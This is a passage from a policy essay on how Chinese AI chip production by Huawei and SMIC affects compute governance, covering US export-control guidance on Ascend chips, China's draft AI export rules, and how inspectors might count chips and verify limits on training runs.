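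The last figure assumes that half of the cards Huawei shipped were 950PRs and that IDC did not count dies. Each estimate was wrong in the direction that helped the speaker's case. McGuire was also defending a policy, but tested it against both a median and a high estimate of Huawei's output, so the conclusion still held when the median estimate for 2025 turned out to be half the likely figure.

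## What Chinese chip production means for governing AI through computing power

Compute governance, the attempt to steer AI development through control or knowledge of computing hardware, sometimes needs figures accurate to within a few percent. But the argument against large H200 sales held under every estimate of Huawei's 2026 output, from 140,000 to 2.4 million H100-equivalents (H100e).

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) sets out the standard case for governing AI through computing power. Developers need chips, data, algorithms and skilled people to build a leading model, and the paper argues that chips are the easiest of these to govern because they are detectable, excludable and quantifiable and come from a concentrated supply chain. At the time, Nvidia had more than 90% of the market for data-centre GPUs, TSMC made most of the world's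 advanced AI chips, and only ASML sold the lithography machines TSMC relied on. Huawei and SMIC now meet part of China's demand outside that supply chain.

### The four properties with a second supply chain

A training cluster is hard to hide because it is large. Sastry and colleagues calculate that 20,000 H100s draw more than 25 megawatts before cooling, and the building also needs land, permits and a big grid connection. Chinese chips make clusters slightly easier to detect, since a developer needs about 41,000 of the best Ascend 950DTs to match the 16-bit speed of 10,000 Nvidia B300s. But a satellite image doesn't show whose chips are inside or what they are running, and an operator could put a cluster underground or inside another industrial site. Export filings and Nvidia's accounts help fill that gap for American chips, but outsiders have no comparable record of Huawei's sales inside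 China.

Excludability means that whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, if necessary by unplugging it. Algorithms are harder to restrict because anyone can copy them once they are published. The US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed. Huawei's Ascend chips are as excludable as Nvidia's, but only Huawei and the Chinese government can refuse to supply them. If the US and Chinese governments disagreed about a buyer, neither could keep that buyer from getting AI chips on its own, at least once Huawei has chips to spare. For now Huawei has very few to spare, and its known sales abroad are tiny.

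Huawei's Ascend chips are also easy to count and rate, but only for someone who can examine them in person. The name 950DT doesn't show whether a chip has 28, 32 or 36 working cores, and analysts still aren't sure whether IDC counted Huawei's cards or its dies. An inspector with access to Huawei's warehouse and sales ledger could probably settle both questions in a day.

The concentration of the supply chain has changed the most. China's own supply chain is concentrated too, with SMIC making most of the advanced dies and CXMT most of the high-bandwidth memory (HBM), but Beijing has authority over both companies. Sastry and colleagues warned that denying chips to China would give it more reason to build a "wholly separate supply chain", which would weaken other countries' ability to govern AI through hardware. China's supply chain isn't fully separate yet, because its factories depend on foreign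 machines. The US and its allies can therefore slow the growth of Chinese output, but they can't decide who gets the chips.

### How far US rules reach Ascend chips

Most proposals for governing chips after their sale rely on the designer's cooperation. One is a location check, in which the chip answers signals from servers in known places and the delay limits how far away it can be. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,000 kilometres away. The chip signs each reply with a secret key, and anyone who extracts the key can fake the chip's location (Scher and Thiergart, 2024, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*). Another proposal is to store a licence on the chip and have the chip slow down or stop working unless a regulator renews the licence. US law could require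 Nvidia to build in such features. Huawei would need the Chinese government's consent, and that government would be very unlikely to let a US agency hold the cryptographic keys.

On paper, US law reaches much further than these tools. BIS told companies in its *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025) that using Huawei's Ascend 910B, 910C or 910D risked violating US export controls. General Prohibition 10 forbids people to buy, sell, finance, store, use or service an item if they know, or are aware of a high probability, that someone broke the export rules in connection with it.

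BIS reasoned that Chinese designers had probably used American software, or that their foundries had used machines based on American technology. Someone would then have needed a licence to send the design to the foundry, and another to send the chips back. BIS thinks that probably nobody got these licences, so it expects anyone planning to use such a chip to ask the supplier for proof of them. The three Ascend chips are only examples, and the same reasoning covers the 950DT, which also exceeds the performance threshold. BIS made an exception for people who obtain a chip solely to analyse it, even if they destroy it in the process, which protects teardown laboratories.

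BIS had used this method before. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, it published lists of aircraft that had apparently flown to Russia or Belarus in breach of US controls, so that nobody who serviced them could plead ignorance. Lichtenbaum (2025) draws this parallel in *Unpacking The BIS Guidance On Chinese AI Chip Use* and reports that BIS officials have told industry groups they read the Ascend guidance very broadly. They would object to a company supplying any part for a server that contains an Ascend chip, or updating software that supports one. Lichtenbaum, a lawyer who once ran export administration at the Commerce Department, calls the legal basis for this unclear, because a company that sells a part for the server is arguably not using or servicing the chip.

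BIS softened its wording soon after the announcement by dropping a reference to the use of Huawei chips "anywhere in the world", according to Fortune (2025), which cited Bloomberg. The change probably affected the tone more than the law, because the guidance still addresses all persons and companies "in the United States and abroad".

China's commerce ministry responded that anyone who implemented or helped to enforce the US measure could be breaking Chinese law, including the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law (Wang (2025), in *China urges US to rectify restrictions on advanced Chinese chips*). In the fuller translation in Geopolitechs' *China Invokes its Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law in Chip War*, the ministry says only that the measures "may constitute" discriminatory restrictions. A multinational with offices in both countries could still face penalties from one government for using Ascends and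 from the other for refusing to. The 2025 warning became more credible in May 2026, when the ministry used such laws to issue a formal order against US sanctions on five Chinese companies over Iranian oil (Xing (2026), in *Sanctions 2026*).

The guidance has had no visible effect inside China on Huawei's rising shipments or on DeepSeek's plan for a large Ascend data centre. BIS can't inspect or fine a Chinese company that has no business abroad. It has more influence over foreign buyers, who may need American chips, software or banks. In the same month that BIS issued the guidance, a Malaysian minister's office withdrew a statement about installing 3,000 Ascends. The timing is consistent with deterrence, although Huawei's chip shortage would have kept its exports low anyway.

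The November 2026 rule kept the worldwide foreign-product provision that the guidance on Huawei's Ascend chips relies on. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule's new licence requirement for data centres applies to controlled chips "wherever located". If the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is right that Ascends are subject to US rules, the requirement could in principle cover a Malaysian data centre that rented Ascends to Chinese customers. But BIS said the rule was meant to protect "sensitive American technology", and the agency can do little about a Chinese developer that rents Ascends from Huawei in China.

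### Denial and verification need different figures

A policy of denial, which tries to keep Chinese developers short of computing power, can tolerate large errors in estimates of Chinese chip production. If Huawei's 2026 output were twice Epoch AI's median estimate, Nvidia would still produce more than 12 times as much. Officials would mainly need to know whether the gap was closing.

A verified agreement between states could work whether Chinese chip output is small or large, as long as both sides know how large it is. For example, if the US and China agreed that neither would train a model above a certain size without the other's consent, each would want to know that the other had no unreported chips with which to train one secretly.

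Scher and Thiergart note that export controls concentrate computing power in fewer countries, which can help an agreement because fewer governments have to take part. They also think cooperation may be unnecessary while the US keeps its lead through controls and strong security, because the US government could regulate the leading developers alone, at least for a while. That argument is weaker if the danger comes from an absolute level of capability, because Huawei's 2026 output, though small beside Nvidia's, is still enough for many training runs larger than any that a developer had publicly reported by early 2024.

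The two aims also conflict. An inspector at SMIC would see which foreign machines it relied on, one at CXMT would learn its memory yields, and one at a packaging plant might find smuggled South Korean memory. This information would help American officials write the next export control. Beijing therefore has little reason to admit inspectors while Washington pursues denial, unless an agreement limits what inspectors can learn or how governments may use it. Nuclear inspectors have faced a similar problem, and Sastry and colleagues describe "information barriers" that confirm a fact about a warhead without revealing its design. A sealed counter at the end of a packaging line could report the number of finished chips without revealing yields.

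### Counting chips and monitoring factories

The verification proposals borrow heavily from arms control. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) describes a system in which states would declare the location, specifications and unique identifier of every advanced AI chip, along with the machines that make such chips. Data-centre chips would be allowed only in factories, data centres, storage or disposal sites, or in transit between them for a limited time. Inspectors would look for large numbers of chips anywhere else.

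Scher and Thiergart would also track chips instead of searching for secret data centres, because only a few factories make the chips. Hidden sites may be hard to find, and improvements in distributed training could let many small sites work as one. Inspectors would first count existing chips and monitor factory output, then use cameras or secure hardware on the chips to confirm that none had moved. Inspectors could start counting immediately if governments let them in, but most of the technical methods need years of development.

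*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) proposes inspecting chip factories to establish how many chips they make and of what kind, possibly with inspectors on site at all times. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) goes further, because it would also monitor what the chips do, through some combination of tamper-proof cameras, on-chip mechanisms and inspectors. In China, proposals like these would involve several kinds of plant:

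| Site | What inspectors would count | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| SMIC's advanced factories | Wafers processed and dies that pass testing | The same factories make phone processors, and yields are secret |
| CXMT and XMC | HBM stacks that pass the final test | Both could also send memory to chips that don't use HBM |
| Packaging plants | Finished packages, each with a unique identifier | Foreign or stockpiled dies and memory may arrive from elsewhere |
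| Huawei's own factories | The same as at SMIC | Outsiders disagree about what the factories make |

The 2025 proposal cites the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, under which inspectors could weigh and scan vehicles leaving former missile factories but not enter the plants. Inspectors outside SMIC's gate would miss a lot, because dies are far easier to smuggle out than missiles. One person can lift a standard carrier of 25 wafers, which, at about 20 finished Ascend 950s per wafer, would contain the compute dies for 500 chips.

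To make 88,000 H100e, a tenth of the estimate for 2026, Huawei would need about 174,000 Ascend 950s and therefore about 8,700 wafers. That is 1.2% of SemiAnalysis's forecast of SMIC's advanced capacity for 2026, and SMIC could pass that many off as ordinary scrap. Memory is much harder to divert unnoticed. If all 174,000 chips were 950DTs, they would need about 870,000 HBM stacks, allowing for failed packages. That is nearly three quarters of the Chinese HBM that Epoch AI expected Huawei to receive in 2026. An inspectorate that could watch only one company should therefore probably choose the memory maker CXMT, though the inspectorate would still miss the 950PR, which uses other memory.

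Chips made before the inspectors arrived would be a bigger problem. The high and low estimates of the computing power smuggled into China through 2025 differ by about 1.3 million H100e, 15 times the 88,000 in the example. Nobody outside China knows exactly how many Ascends Huawei built from TSMC's dies. An agreement would have to begin with a declaration of existing stocks, which inspectors could check using sales records and visits to data centres.

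China would presumably demand the same access to the other side's chips. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce 23 million H100e in 2026, so undercounting Nvidia's output by 1% would miss 230,000 H100e, more than two and a half times as many as undercounting Huawei's by 10%. Chinese inspectors would need access to TSMC's plants in Taiwan, which would be politically difficult for everyone involved.

Scher and Thiergart discuss a less intrusive option, limiting the links between chips. Groups of, say, 128 chips could have fast internal connections but only enough outside bandwidth to send and receive text, so they could run models but not efficiently join a large training run. A limit on the number of chips per group would favour Nvidia, because 128 B300s have about four times the 16-bit speed of 128 950DTs, and Huawei relies on much larger groups to make up for its weaker chips. Negotiators could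 avoid this by setting the limit in total processing performance (TPP).

### What a 10% error could hide

Suppose Epoch AI's estimate of 880,000 H100e is 10% too low. Then 88,000 H100e are uncounted. An H100 performs 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, and a training run might use 40% of that for 90 days, or 7.776 million seconds:

88,000 × 989 trillion × 0.4 × 7.776 million = about 2.7 × 10^26 operations.

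| Threshold or training run | Operations | What the uncounted chips could do in 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 (2024) | About 3.3 × 10^24 | About 80 such runs |
| EU AI Act, presumption of systemic risk | 10^25 | 27 times the threshold |
| GPT-4 (2023) | About 2 × 10^25 | About 14 such runs |
| US reporting threshold of 2023 | 10^26 | 2.7 times the threshold |
| China's draft control on AI models (2026) | 10^26 | 2.7 times the threshold |
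| Grok 4 (2025) | About 5 × 10^26 | About half of one run |

The figure for V3 is its 37 billion active parameters multiplied by 14.8 trillion tokens and by six. Sastry and colleagues cite the figure for GPT-4, and the figure for Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, comes from Epoch AI's database of models. The US threshold was part of an executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025.

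Utilisation of 40% is optimistic for Ascends. At the 30% that Huawei reported for Pangu Ultra MoE, the total falls to 2.0 × 10^26 operations. But an error of 10% is modest. The slower speed of the first 950PR card could alone lower the estimate by 8.5%, even if the chip count were correct. At 40% utilisation, an error of less than 4% would be enough for a run of 10^26 operations, and an error of 0.4% for a run that exceeds the EU's threshold.

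Uncounted chips might be spread across hundreds of ordinary data centres, doing ordinary work, rather than gathered in a secret cluster, and the estimate could just as easily be too high. To use them for one large run, somebody would have to bring them together. At the H100's efficiency, 88,000 H100e would draw about 112 megawatts before cooling, and Ascends would probably draw more. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 140 data centres worldwide were above 100 megawatts in 2023, so intelligence agencies would have a good chance of noticing a new one. But the chips could instead be split among 35 sites with about 5,000 Ascends each. Scher and Thiergart think a state determined to cheat might do this, and that inspectors may have to monitor even fairly small data centres.

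Inspectors could also check what declared chips had been used for, which Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting. At 40% utilisation, a run of 10^26 operations takes about 70 million H100-hours. A declared site with 88,000 H100e has 190 million hours available in 90 days, so its operator would have to account for at least 120 million of them to show that no such run had taken place. Inspectors could rerun samples of the declared work, but only in a data centre that both sides trusted not to leak it. If the country had other sites, the unexplained hours across all its sites would have to total less than 70 million.

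### China's draft controls and the talks with Washington

China has started to write its own rules for exporting AI technology. On 16 October 2026, the commerce and science ministries published a draft that would add 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and solar power to China's export control catalogue. It would ban the export of 14 and restrict the export of the other 26. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), 23 of the 40 technologies concern AI. *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣智慧, 2026), an article in a Chinese current affairs magazine, reports that chips and computing clusters appear only among the restricted technologies. Exporters have to register in advance until the final rules take effect.

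The draft restricts the technology behind a large model if developers trained it with at least 10^26 operations, if it has at least 2 trillion parameters, or if it ranks among the world's ten best. Foreigners could still use Chinese models through apps and programming interfaces, and technology that is already public is exempt. The training threshold is the same one Washington used in 2023. To apply it, Chinese officials would need to know how much computing power developers have used, and a verified agreement would require the same information. But the draft controls what leaves China, so it sets no limit on training inside the country and doesn't oblige Huawei to publish its output.

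The draft could also affect chip designers that want to leave China. 荣智慧 traces the policy partly to Manus, a company that developed an AI agent in China, moved to Singapore in 2025 and agreed to sell itself to Meta. Chinese regulators blocked the sale in April 2026. Under the draft rules, transferring restricted technology to a foreign owner would require permission. A designer that wanted to move abroad to regain access to TSMC could then face controls from both governments, since the US rule depends on where the ultimate parent company is.

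China has several reasons to keep production figures private. Any official number could help one side of the US debate over chip sales. Accurate figures for dies and memory would also reveal how much came from stockpiled TSMC dies or from smugglers. Huawei does publish numbers that make it look strong, such as its count of installed systems. No Chinese official appears to have set out a policy of secrecy, and ordinary commercial caution would explain much of why the figures aren't published, since Nvidia doesn't publish a full count of its chips either.

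The United States and China have begun to talk about AI, but in very general terms. In September 2026 they announced a dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). After President Trump met President Xi in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails", while the Chinese account said AI should remain "always under human control". Catherine Thorbecke reports both statements in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) and notes that Trump gave no details.

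Unlike an incident channel, a limit on training runs would require a great deal of information about chips, but neither government has announced an exchange of production figures. In the same month as the summit, the US cut off Chinese designers' remaining access to foreign foundries. The cutoff gives Beijing a reason to bargain over chips, but probably makes it less willing to let Americans visit SMIC's plants.

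### Efficient algorithms and inference

Even a perfect count of chips would become less informative as algorithms improve. DeepSeek V3, released less than two years after the original GPT-4, matched or beat it on most public tests with about a sixth of the training computation. Sastry and colleagues accept that any given capability gets cheaper every year, but argue that the most capable models keep getting more expensive. Only a few developers can therefore build them, and governments can still find those developers through their hardware.

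This reply works well for denial, which concerns who is ahead, but less well for an agreement meant to prevent a particular dangerous capability. If the computation needed for that capability halves every year, a run that takes 32,500 H100e for 90 days in 2026 would take about 8,100 in 2028. The tolerable error would shrink from 3.7% to 0.9% of Huawei's 2026 output. Inspectors would have to become more accurate while the older, less carefully recorded chips became more useful.

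Some dangerous models may need very little hardware. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took fewer than 10^23 operations to train, which about 33 H100s could do in 90 days. Researchers removed the safety training from one of Meta's Llama 2 models with one GPU and $200. Sastry and colleagues concede that compute governance can't catch such cases and recommend it only for risks from a small number of very large general models.

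Newer models often improve their answers by reasoning for longer during inference, so a developer can get more out of a model without a larger training run. A limit on training operations would miss this, as would limits on the links between chips, which are deliberately designed not to restrict inference. Reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model learns from its own attempts, makes training even harder to distinguish from inference because the chips spend much of their time generating those attempts.

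But running a model for millions of users, or running thousands of copies that each reason for hours, also takes a lot of chips. Sastry and colleagues point out that inference already uses most of the world's AI computing power, so counting chips shows who could deploy AI on a large scale even when it reveals little about training. This matters especially for China, where developers use domestic chips mostly for inference. Governments could limit a country's total computing power instead of the size of each training run. They would then have to count every Ascend, including the 950PRs that inspectors could not trace through HBM.
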